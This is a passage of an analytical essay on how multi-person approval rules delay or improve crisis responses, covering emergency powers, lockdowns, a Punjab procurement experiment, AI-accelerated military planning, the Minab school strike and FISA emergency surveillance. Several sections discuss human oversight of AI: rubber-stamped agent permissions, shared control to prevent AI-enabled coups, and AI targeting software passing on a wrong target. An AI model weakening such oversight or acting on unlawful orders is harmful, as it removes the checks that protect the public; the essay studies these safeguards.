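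These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If both read the same wrong report, the second will probably pass whatever the first passed, and the rule adds only delay. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they expect a colleague to catch mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that when each reviewer is more likely than not to judge both good and bad proposals correctly, each does best to follow their own judgment whatever the others do. But they take the reviewers' accuracy as given, so their result doesn't account for less careful reading.

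### Errors caught and misuse deterred

The model assumes everyone has the same goal, so it covers errors but not misuse. When a second approver catches an error, there is usually a record, such as a refused request or a corrected form. Deterred misuse rarely leaves one, because an official who expects a refusal doesn't file the request.

Suppose an official who signs alone would steer ten of a thousand contracts to friends. Under a two-signature rule, the official tries once, is refused and gives up. The rule has prevented ten bad contracts, but an auditor would find only a thousand delays and one refusal, and might conclude that it was nearly useless. The auditor could just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit the rule with deterring thefts that nobody had planned. Counting only delays therefore leaves out the rule's benefit, which could be large or close to nothing.

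Misuse that happened is easier to count than misuse that was prevented. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115 as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to declare an unlawful emergency, and political turmoil was more likely than natural disaster to lead to one. Countries whose constitutions list more grounds for an emergency also had more unlawful ones, which fits the idea that looser rules invite abuse.

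They also found that, among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, countries with two legislative chambers were more likely to have unlawful ones than countries with one. This doesn't fit the hope that more approvers mean less abuse. A second chamber may give a government one more rule to break, or a slow chamber may tempt the government to go around it.

The pandemic reversed part of the pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that countries with a better rule of law also had a higher risk. Governments that normally obey demanding rules may have had more rules to break when they hurried, but this doesn't explain why permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk. Unlawful declarations are also a poor measure of harm, because a government that skips a vote to close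 schools a day sooner counts the same as one that uses an epidemic to silence its critics.

### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more advantages in an emergency. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concentrated power saved lives.

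Their original analysis covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. It compared the number killed with the number affected, allowing for income, population, region and type of government. The two researchers scored each constitution on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on what it gains by doing so, including powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the press. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link with deaths.

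The ease-of-declaration score is more relevant to approvals because it includes whether anyone else has to consent. Overall, it had no statistically significant effect on deaths. For earthquakes and floods, easier declaration was associated with more deaths as the number of people affected rose. These data show no sign that requiring consent increases deaths, though comparisons this rough could easily miss a small effect.

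The extra powers themselves are less likely to have caused the deaths. The link with deaths was about the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, and powers that nobody has invoked can hardly slow a rescue. Something else about these countries may explain both their constitutions and their death tolls. Bjørnskov and Voigt found earlier that disaster-prone countries give their governments less emergency power. Such countries also get more practice at handling disasters, which could keep deaths down. But the later analysis found almost no relation between disaster risk and emergency powers, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding.

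It is also hard to tell from a constitution how many officials must approve sending a rescue helicopter. A president who can dissolve parliament may still oversee a slow ministry, and the Katrina requests stalled in offices well below the president.

### Which governments locked down first

Nearly every government had to decide whether to lock down within the same few months of Covid-19, which makes the pandemic a better basis for comparison than scattered earthquakes. *Managing Pandemics* (2023), which covers 178 countries, estimated that lockdowns saved about 3.6 million lives in developed countries within 100 days. If checks on power had delayed lockdowns by even a week or two, many more people could have died.

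Studies disagree about whether autocracies responded to the coronavirus faster than democracies. Hallerberg and Wehner (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, looked at 188 countries and found that democracies locked down faster. Piazza and Stronko, in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, found that authoritarian governments reached their strictest measures sooner, though those measures were no stricter than elsewhere. Piazza and Stronko advise democracies to counteract checks and balances in a crisis. Other comparisons found no difference in speed.

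The studies disagree partly because they timed different things. Hallerberg and Wehner looked at when lockdowns began. Piazza and Stronko measured the time from a country's first reported cases to its strictest policy, so an autocracy that hid its early cases would look fast. A government may also reach its strictest policy late because it started with moderate rules and tightened them as infections rose. Their advice on checks and balances goes well beyond this evidence, because regime type doesn't measure how many people must approve a decision. An autocrat may get information through a long chain of officials who are afraid to report bad news.

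Having several decision-makers may even speed up a response. *Democracy against COVID-19* summarizes a 2020 analysis by Shvetsova and colleagues, which attributed democracies' faster response to duplicate information channels and policymaking bodies. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this works like a polyarchy. If a mayor, a governor and a national minister can each close schools, schools close as soon as the most worried of the three decides to act, but if all three must agree, closure has to wait for the least worried. Counting both arrangements as "divided power" could hide a large effect of each.

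Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, came closer to counting approvers by studying veto players, the people or parties whose agreement a government needs to change policy. They barely affected how governments imposed lockdowns in the first wave, when left-wing governments acted faster and more strictly than right-wing ones. They had a strong influence later, when governments lifted the restrictions. Jahn attributes this to democracies setting aside their usual checks while infections were rising and then restoring them. If so, his result shows that rich democracies can suspend approvals under pressure and bring them back, but not that keeping the approvals would have been harmless.

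Death counts are a less reliable guide than dates to how extra approvals affect a crisis response. Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared 80 countries and found that those with more powerful regional governments had more Covid-19 deaths in 2020, while the number of parties in the legislature made no significant difference. They attribute the higher deaths to friction between levels of government. But their figure for the United States is 351 deaths per thousand people, which would be more than a third of the population. The country had roughly 351,000 deaths that year, so the figures look like total deaths in thousands. Federal countries such as the United States, Brazil and India tend to be large, and large countries have more deaths regardless of who must approve decisions. The study controls for population density and age but not for population size, which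 may explain most of its main result.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

An experiment avoids the trouble with comparing countries because researchers randomly assign people to different rules. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran one with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, described in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. It involved about 600 officers who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices in 26 districts. Normally, a government accountant had to approve the paperwork before a supplier got paid.

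The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including cash they could spend without the accountant's prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accountant could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good purchasing, a third got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth continued as before.

Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was larger where the accountant tended to hold approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they worked where the accountant did not cause delays. Slow approvers therefore seem to have caused much of the damage, and a prompt one may have done little harm.

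The experiment also gives some evidence about misuse, which the studies of lockdown dates can't. An officer taking kickbacks would probably have paid suppliers more, yet prices fell when the accountants lost some of their control. The accountants may have contributed to the misuse, since someone who can hold up a payment can ask for something in return for releasing it.

Researchers still collected detailed records of what the officers bought, and auditors could examine purchases afterwards. *VoxDev's Autonomy*, the team's own summary, recommends combining more autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. The experiment didn't test what would happen if both kinds of check disappeared, or whether a permanent change would slowly attract officers who wanted to steal.

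Applying the 9% to an emergency would be a mistake. Toner has a familiar price, so an auditor can spot an overpayment months later, and a late delivery is a nuisance. In a pandemic, a delay can lose the supplier altogether, which makes prior approval more harmful than it was in Punjab. But nobody knows the right price for a mask at that point or how many masks hospitals need, and a bad order can be huge, as Britain's £9.9 billion of unused protective equipment showed. Both sides of Sah and Stiglitz's trade-off get larger in a crisis, and the experiment doesn't show which grows faster.

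## Which delays remain when AI does the work

In Punjab, as in nearly all the cases so far, people did all the work. When an AI system drafts the request, finds the approver or carries out the decision, some stages of a response get much shorter, and the wait for approval becomes a larger share of the total time. Direct evidence of this is recent and comes mostly from military planning. For most stages, the older cases show what caused the delay, and we infer that AI would remove the cause.

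### Stage by stage

| Stage | Likely effect of AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Shorter where cameras, sensors or records pick it up | Some evidence, from wildfires |
| Framing a request | Much shorter | Evidence, from Air Force experiments |
| Finding the approver | Shorter | Inference from January 6 and September 11 |
| Waiting in the queue | Longer, unless reviewing capacity keeps up | Inference from queue arithmetic and pandemic buying |
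| Deliberation | Legal and cost checks shorter, judgment about the same | Mostly inference |
| Disagreement | Little change | Inference from Katrina and cyber operations |
| Relaying the decision | Close to zero | Inference from September 11 |
| Mobilization | Close to zero for digital acts, little change for physical ones | Inference from several cases |

In California, software watches a network of more than a thousand cameras for smoke. Neal Driscoll, who directs the network, has said that the system detected about 30% of some 1,200 confirmed fires in 2024 before anyone called 911. Staff check the image before sending a crew. Earlier notice helps only if someone acts on it, as New Orleans's late evacuation showed.

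AI could have written FEMA's billion-dollar request for supplies in seconds, but people would still have had to settle what FEMA meant by "full logistics support", which took up part of that day. Software could also have checked the Civil Air Patrol's prices against the Air Force's before anyone signed, but faster review would not clarify a test as vague as "appropriateness".

On January 6, police and city officials asked for troops on a phone call with generals who couldn't approve the request. A system with an up-to-date list of who could approve each request would have called someone else. It would have helped less with the misunderstanding between Miller and McCarthy, who knew whom to ask but disagreed about what had been approved. Software could also have relayed the September 11 shoot-down order in seconds instead of at least 16 minutes, but the air defense sector's officers would have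 been just as unsure how the pilots should act on it.

AI seems least likely to shorten delays caused by disagreement. President Bush and Governor Blanco both had enough staff to draft proposals, but they disagreed about who should command the National Guard. AI may help officials find a compromise, but it also writes objections as quickly as requests. Under President Obama's rules, an agency that wanted to block a cyber operation had to find a lawyer with time to write the memo, which AI could now draft.

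### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has timed AI at the framing stage in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second experiment, in 2025, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

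Some of the AI plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the press release with the more measured account that a general on the project gave a few days later.

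The third experiment had better results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human planners took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one tool made fewer errors than the human planners. Comparing the best tool's 97% with the typical human result is not fair. The Air Force also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", which would mean they took nearly two minutes, not less than one.

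Even with those reservations, the gap is too large to be an artifact of the test. The better quality may matter as much as the speed, because an approver who gets a workable plan doesn't have to send it back, as the Pentagon's directorate sent back the request for helicopters after Katrina. But the experiments timed only the writing of plans. A commander still has to choose one, and before that choice faster drafting can save at most the 16 to 19 minutes that people needed to write them.

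### More requests for the same approvers

In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. In practice, software would rank the solutions and the officer would pick from a shortlist for each problem, so most of the selection would be automated.

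The queue grows when AI lets people make more requests. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, said that this output lets commanders carry out several "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) at once. Each one needs its own permission. Waits rise steeply as an approver nears full capacity, as the earlier queue example showed. Suppose that AI doubles the requests reaching an approver from 10 to 20 a day, and that AI summaries cut the time each one takes by a third. The approver's capacity rises from 12 requests a day to 18, so an office that used to keep up now falls behind by two requests every day.

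The pandemic gives this inference some support. Offers of equipment flooded British buyers and applications to authorize tests flooded the FDA, even though people had to write each one. AI would remove most of the effort of writing them.

Approvers can keep up with a growing queue by reading less. Programmers who use coding agents already face this choice, because the agents ask for permission before they edit files or run commands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so we can't tell from this figure whether users are judging quickly and well or rubber-stamping.

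Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that many users stop approving each step. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in when needed. Government officials often can't do this because the rule requires their signature, so they can save time only by reading less before they sign. Findings about programmers working on their own code also apply only loosely to officials approving payments or strikes, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes people caught.

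### Digital acts and physical ones

Payments, network blocks and licenses are entries in computer systems, which software can make as soon as someone authorizes them. Nearly all the time between the request and the act is therefore authorization delay. Troops and trucks still have to travel, and AI would not have made the Navy's ships sail faster to Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina.

The difference also affects how much harm a slow approval does. Write A for the time that approval takes and P for the time that preparation takes. If preparation has to wait for permission, the action starts after A + P. If the two can overlap, it starts after

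max(A, P).

If approval takes one day and sailing takes four, ships that leave before approval arrive after four days instead of five, so the approval adds no delay. The Navy did this with *Bataan*. For a digital act, the physical time P is close to zero, so the total is the approval time A whether or not the two overlap. Approval delays are therefore easiest to avoid in physical operations, provided that people feel free to prepare before approval, as Northern Command's staff did not before Katrina.

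The contaminated water main shows both effects. Suppose AI spots the contamination in 5 minutes instead of 40, drafts the request in 1 instead of 10, reaches the health officer in 1 instead of 15, and passes on the decision at once. It also sends a crew to fetch the missing valve key while the officials decide, and sends the crews to different valves. The health officer's other call, the reading and the argument about the hospital still take 30 minutes. The main closes after 37 minutes instead of 150. Authorization delay falls from 50 minutes to 31, but its share of the response rises from a third to 84%.

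### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a share s of a job can't be sped up and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. Take a 24-hour response that includes 3 hours of approval, so that s is 12.5%. If AI cuts the other 21 hours to 1, then k is 21 and the response becomes six times as fast, taking 4 hours in all. Approval has gone from 12.5% of the total to 75%, though it still takes 3 hours. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the response could never be more than eight times as fast.

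A rising percentage does not by itself mean more harm. The approvers take as long as before, and removing the approval would save the same 3 hours in either case. How much those hours matter depends on how the harm builds up. The table reuses the earlier hypothetical crises, with a dam that fails after 3 hours.

| Crisis | Harm from 3 hours of approval, 24-hour response | Harm from 3 hours of approval, 4-hour response |
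|---|---|---|
| Bad water makes 10 people ill each day | 1.3 people | 1.3 people |
| 100 people are trapped, and the number alive halves each day | 4.5 people | 8.1 people |
| An outbreak of 100 cases doubles every two days | 6.0 cases | 4.5 cases |
| A dam fails after 3 hours with 100 people below it | 0 people | 100 people |

When losses build at a steady rate, the wait for authorization does as much harm as it did before AI sped up the work. In the rescue, the same wait causes nearly twice as many deaths, because it now falls in the first hours, when more people are still alive. In the outbreak, it does less harm, because AI has moved the whole response earlier, when there are fewer cases.

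AI changes the outcome most in the dam case. Without AI, the rest of the work took 21 hours, so the response came far too late with or without the approval. With AI, the response takes one hour without approval and four hours with it, so whether the people below the dam get out depends on the approval. In a flash flood like the one in Texas, waiting for a signature would lead to far more deaths if rescue crews could otherwise arrive within the hour.

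### When the threat speeds up too

The discussion so far has assumed that the threat moves at the same speed as before. That is reasonable for floods, earthquakes and epidemics, but not for an opponent who also has AI. Suppose an intruder needs 30 hours to steal a ministry's files and the ministry needs 24 hours to stop the theft, including 3 hours for approval. The ministry has six hours to spare. If AI cuts the theft to 2 hours and the ministry's other work to 1, approval has to take less than an hour for the ministry to stop the theft in time. A 3-hour approval, which used to take a tenth of the time the intruder needed, would now take one and a half times as long as the theft. Criminal intruders have already become much faster, as the figures on breakout time showed.

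Officials make the same argument about drones. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive on defending against them, and a spokesperson for the task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The approvals at issue were for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A purchase that takes too long leaves a base undefended for months, but that delay is not evidence of how long a soldier waits for permission to fire.

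### Reviews that one official can waive

Existing US rules on AI mostly require approval of a system before anyone uses it, not approval of each action it takes. The best-known is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out.

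Certain autonomous and semi-autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, in addition to the usual weapons review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in a case of "urgent military need". A law summarized by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and the expected duration.

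All six consents come before the weapon reaches the field, so they add no time to a decision in battle. They may delay the arrival of a useful weapon, but nobody can say by how long, because the reviews have left hardly any record. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no program had met the conditions or officials had waived the review.

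The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. It criticizes earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, about three weeks before the deadline.

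Civilian agencies follow White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It calls an AI system "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects and arrange for human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, with written reasons, if meeting it would make people less safe overall or unacceptably impede critical work. A FEMA system that decides who gets aid would very likely count as high-impact, and a hurricane would be an obvious time to grant a waiver.

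Both rules therefore replace several checks with one person's decision when time is short. This is quick if that person is available, but it depends on a single official, as FEMA's spending depended on Noem. Neither rule clearly covers software that recommends actions for a person to approve one by one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and the war in Iran had already shown why that might matter.

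### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The military planned many of these strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven merges satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture and suggests units, weapons and routes for striking a target. An officer can choose a target and a way to attack it by clicking on a screen. Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

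Planning got faster. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Maven turns hours or days of work into minutes. *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes the Washington Post, whose sources said Maven turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". It is less clear how much this contributed to the first day's total. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed, and Al-Monitor assumes that it played a central role.

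With enough staff, requiring a second signature would not have delayed strikes on the first day's thousand targets. Many were probably fixed sites that the military had listed long before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers would have checked such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and many people can review different targets at the same time. The average of one target every 86 seconds therefore doesn't show how long each review could take. If each target needed two reviewers for 30 minutes each, a thousand targets would take 1,000 hours of work, or 42 people on two 12-hour shifts.

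The weakness was a shortage of reviewers. Planners added hundreds of new sites to the target lists in the weeks before the war, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report warning that oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded.

### The school in Minab

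On that first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016.

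An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but the analyst's software was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, says people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly worked out the coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images. Commanders can order an optional extra check on the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has said publicly whether they did so here.

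AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and said an AI search might have found the school, since it appeared in Iranian business listings. Later reports pointed more toward AI. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, Bloomberg found in September that Pentagon investigators blamed old imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision.

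These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in the database, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and a person probably approved it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures. The Pentagon could settle much of this, but it has not published its inquiry. The findings reached Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay came from a need to look further into failures going back years. Newsweek reported in late November that the findings were still unpublished.

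Another approver probably wouldn't have saved the school. A second reviewer who opened the same file would have seen a naval building and most likely repeated the first one's mistake. Someone who looked at a current map might have caught it in minutes. The delay would also have done little harm, because a building doesn't move and officers could have held back this one target while the other thousand strikes went ahead. That is a judgment from the published facts, since no official has said what harm a day's delay at Minab would have done.

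Approval can also be faster because the approver is doing less. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, told a newspaper quoted by Klare that approving targets could become "a mere formality" if people simply trust the machine. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Measuring only approval time would make faster but careless approvals look like an improvement.

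Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Comparing each target with current public maps would add seconds to an approval, but this check would help only if a warning stops the strike until someone investigates. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software already carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

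## Keeping several approvers while acting in time

At Minab, another approver's job would have been to catch a mistake. But some researchers want several people to control a government's most powerful AI systems so that one official can't use them to seize power.

### Proposals for shared control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone planning a coup has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI systems that obeyed one leader did those people's work, the leader would need hardly anyone else. They therefore oppose letting a single official direct such systems, and they want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. Dividing control may not be enough, since *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that fragmented government systems carry authoritarian risks of their own.

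In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes giving the second approval to Congress. By default, the law would forbid the executive branch to use advanced AI in the areas most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would have to describe it to Congress, including its safeguards and who may operate it, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing it. Agencies could build and test systems without asking Congress.

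The proposal has no exception for emergencies, though the need for one may be smaller than it seems. Congress would approve a system before anyone used it and would not review each later act. Approval would therefore add time during a crisis only if the crisis called for a system Congress had not yet approved.

### The argument from speed

Critics of shared control can argue from speed, in four steps:

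1. Some crises move too fast for several people to approve the response.
2. In those crises, the delay does serious harm.
3. No way of arranging the approvers avoids the delay.
4. The delay does more harm than the errors and misuse that the extra approvers prevent.

If all four claims are true, one official should be able to direct the AI alone, at least in an emergency.

Cyberattacks best support the claim that some crises move too fast for several people to approve a response. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign military's AI probing the controls of the US power grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes, an American AI system counterattacks under permission given in advance. An officer learns of it at 3:51, and the president hears at breakfast. Rozenshtein presents this as a warning about unchecked power, but it also shows why a government might not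 want to wait for signatures.

However, a crisis that fast would outrun a single approver too. Let p be the chance that one approver answers before the deadline. If two approvers get the request at the same moment and reply independently, the chance that both answer in time is p². Requiring the second approver therefore lowers the chance of meeting the deadline by

p − p² = p(1 − p),

which is never more than 25 percentage points. The table assumes, as before, that replies take an hour on average and vary exponentially.

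| Deadline | One named approver | Both of two | Any two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 42 minutes | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

With a three-minute deadline, nearly every request fails under any of these rules, so the choice is between permission in advance and no action. With six hours, requiring a second approver hardly affects whether approval comes in time. The speed argument against requiring one is strongest for deadlines in between, where a pool of eligible approvers does better than one named official.

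January 6 is probably the best documented evidence that the delay does serious harm, though nobody knows how many injuries earlier help would have prevented. In several other cases the wait did little damage. The argument rests more on what could happen, such as a dam failing while a request sits unanswered, than on what inquiries have found.

Weighing that harm against what the approvers prevent is even harder. The best evidence that extra approval can be worth little is the experiment in Punjab, where prices fell when accountants lost some of their control over purchases. But overpaying for toner is a small loss that an auditor can find later, while approvers in a crisis may be preventing a seizure of power, which a government may not be able to undo.

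Suppose that waiting for a second approver causes 60 deaths a year across all emergencies, and that a seizure of power would do as much harm as a million deaths. The second approver is then worth keeping if it cuts the yearly chance of a seizure by more than 0.006 percentage points. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so I would distrust anyone who says the comparison clearly favors one side. The second approver may also prevent nothing if a president appoints both approvers and can fire them both, because both may approve whatever the president wants.

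AI also changes what a second approver has to do. The air defense officers' hesitation over the shoot-down order on September 11 was a check, though nobody had designed it as one. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that government AI systems would by default neither resist an unlawful order nor leak it to the press. Today, an order that needs only one approver still needs many people to carry it out. If AI carried it out instead, that approver could be acting alone, and a second approver would have to do some of the checking that staff used to do.

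Governments and companies already run arrangements meant to avoid the delay, so the claim that no arrangement avoids it is the easiest to test. In the example of the contaminated water main, getting two signatures took 50 minutes. Having both officials on duty in the same room would have saved the 25 minutes spent finding the health officer and waiting for another call to end. If they had also agreed beforehand what to do about the hospital's branch, they would not have had to argue about it, and permission would have come after 10 minutes, as fast as if the duty manager had decided alone.

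### Surveillance first, a judge within a week

The US government normally needs two approvals to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the attorney general must approve the application, and then a judge on a special court must find probable cause. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance and get the judge's approval afterwards.

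The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* sets the current rule. The attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order before surveillance begins and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general or a deputy must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

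If the judge refuses, the government may not use what it learned in any court or other official proceeding. It also may not use information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the judge to notify the Americans named in the application, although the government can ask to postpone this. The British Treasury's late refusals in the pandemic had no such effect, because the health department had already spent the money.

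The procedure is fast because the judge only has to be notified before the surveillance starts. The attorney general still has to be satisfied about the facts, which can take a long time. A U.S. Senate report describes agents who spent "three critical weeks" before September 11 looking for a link between a suspected terrorist and a foreign power, because they needed that link to get a FISA warrant to search the suspect's belongings. Emergency approval would not have helped, since it requires the same facts. The legal standard caused the delay, so reducing the number of approvers would not have removed it.

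Attorneys general used the power rarely at first. *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that by early 2003 John Ashcroft had authorized more than 170 emergency searches since September 11, compared with 47 by other attorneys general over the previous 20 years, a yearly rate roughly 50 times as high. The government made more than 1,000 FISA applications in 2002, according to Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout*, so emergencies probably accounted for about a tenth. These figures come from an unusual period and from before Congress extended the limit to seven days, so recent ones would be more useful.

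This arrangement suits actions that someone can stop and partly undo. A judge can end a wiretap and keep the recordings out of court, although agents will still know what they heard. Reviewing a missile strike a week later cannot undo it. The procedure works fairly well for unforeseen emergencies because the law does not list which events qualify, but it covers only a few kinds of action that Congress anticipated.

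O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that government AI could act too quickly and on too large a scale for courts to intervene. A seven-day limit made sense when surveillance required teams of people. An AI system could search millions of records in that time, so a limit on how much it may do before the review might matter more than the number of days.

### Two people in a capsule

US missile crews show that several people can agree within minutes. Air Force officers work in pairs on 24-hour shifts in underground control centers, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). When a launch order arrives, they go through a checklist aloud and confirm each step.

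In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese describes the final steps of a missile launch. The two members of a crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which sends one "launch vote" to the missile. A launch requires votes from two separate crews, so at least four people must act. If one control center tries to block an authorized launch, several others can overrule it. The Air Force wants to prevent unauthorized launches and ensure that authorized ones happen, so it gives no single crew the power to start or stop a launch.

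Minuteman launch crews are fast partly because being available is their job, so nobody has to find them and requests don't wait in a queue. They also train for about nine days a month in simulators and classrooms. The newer launch console helps too. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* notes that it is faster than older ones but still needs two people.

The larger reason is that the crews use codes to check only whether the order is genuine, and do not decide whether launching is wise. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that only the president could authorize a launch. Many other people must concur, but they do not share in that decision, so the system is a poor model for preventing a single leader from misusing power.

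A government could still copy the staffing. Keeping two approvers awake and present at all hours takes 17,520 hours of work a year, or about ten people working 1,800 hours each. That is a small expense for overseeing AI systems that could shut down a power grid or send troops into a city. The approvers would need to understand those systems and have real power to refuse. They might also get bored, and an approver who sees one serious request a year gets little practice at judging such requests.

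The arrangement works best where officials can decide in advance what would justify the action. They can do this for missile alerts, which is why Hawaii's new rule requiring two people to send one adds so little delay. In a novel epidemic, two officers could confirm in seconds that a request to close the airports came from the health secretary, but they would have no ready-made checklist for judging whether closing them was right.

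### Breaking the glass

Computer systems often let a user skip approval and answer for it later. Google's breakglass mechanism does this, and hospitals have similar overrides so that a doctor can open an unconscious patient's records without first getting permission.

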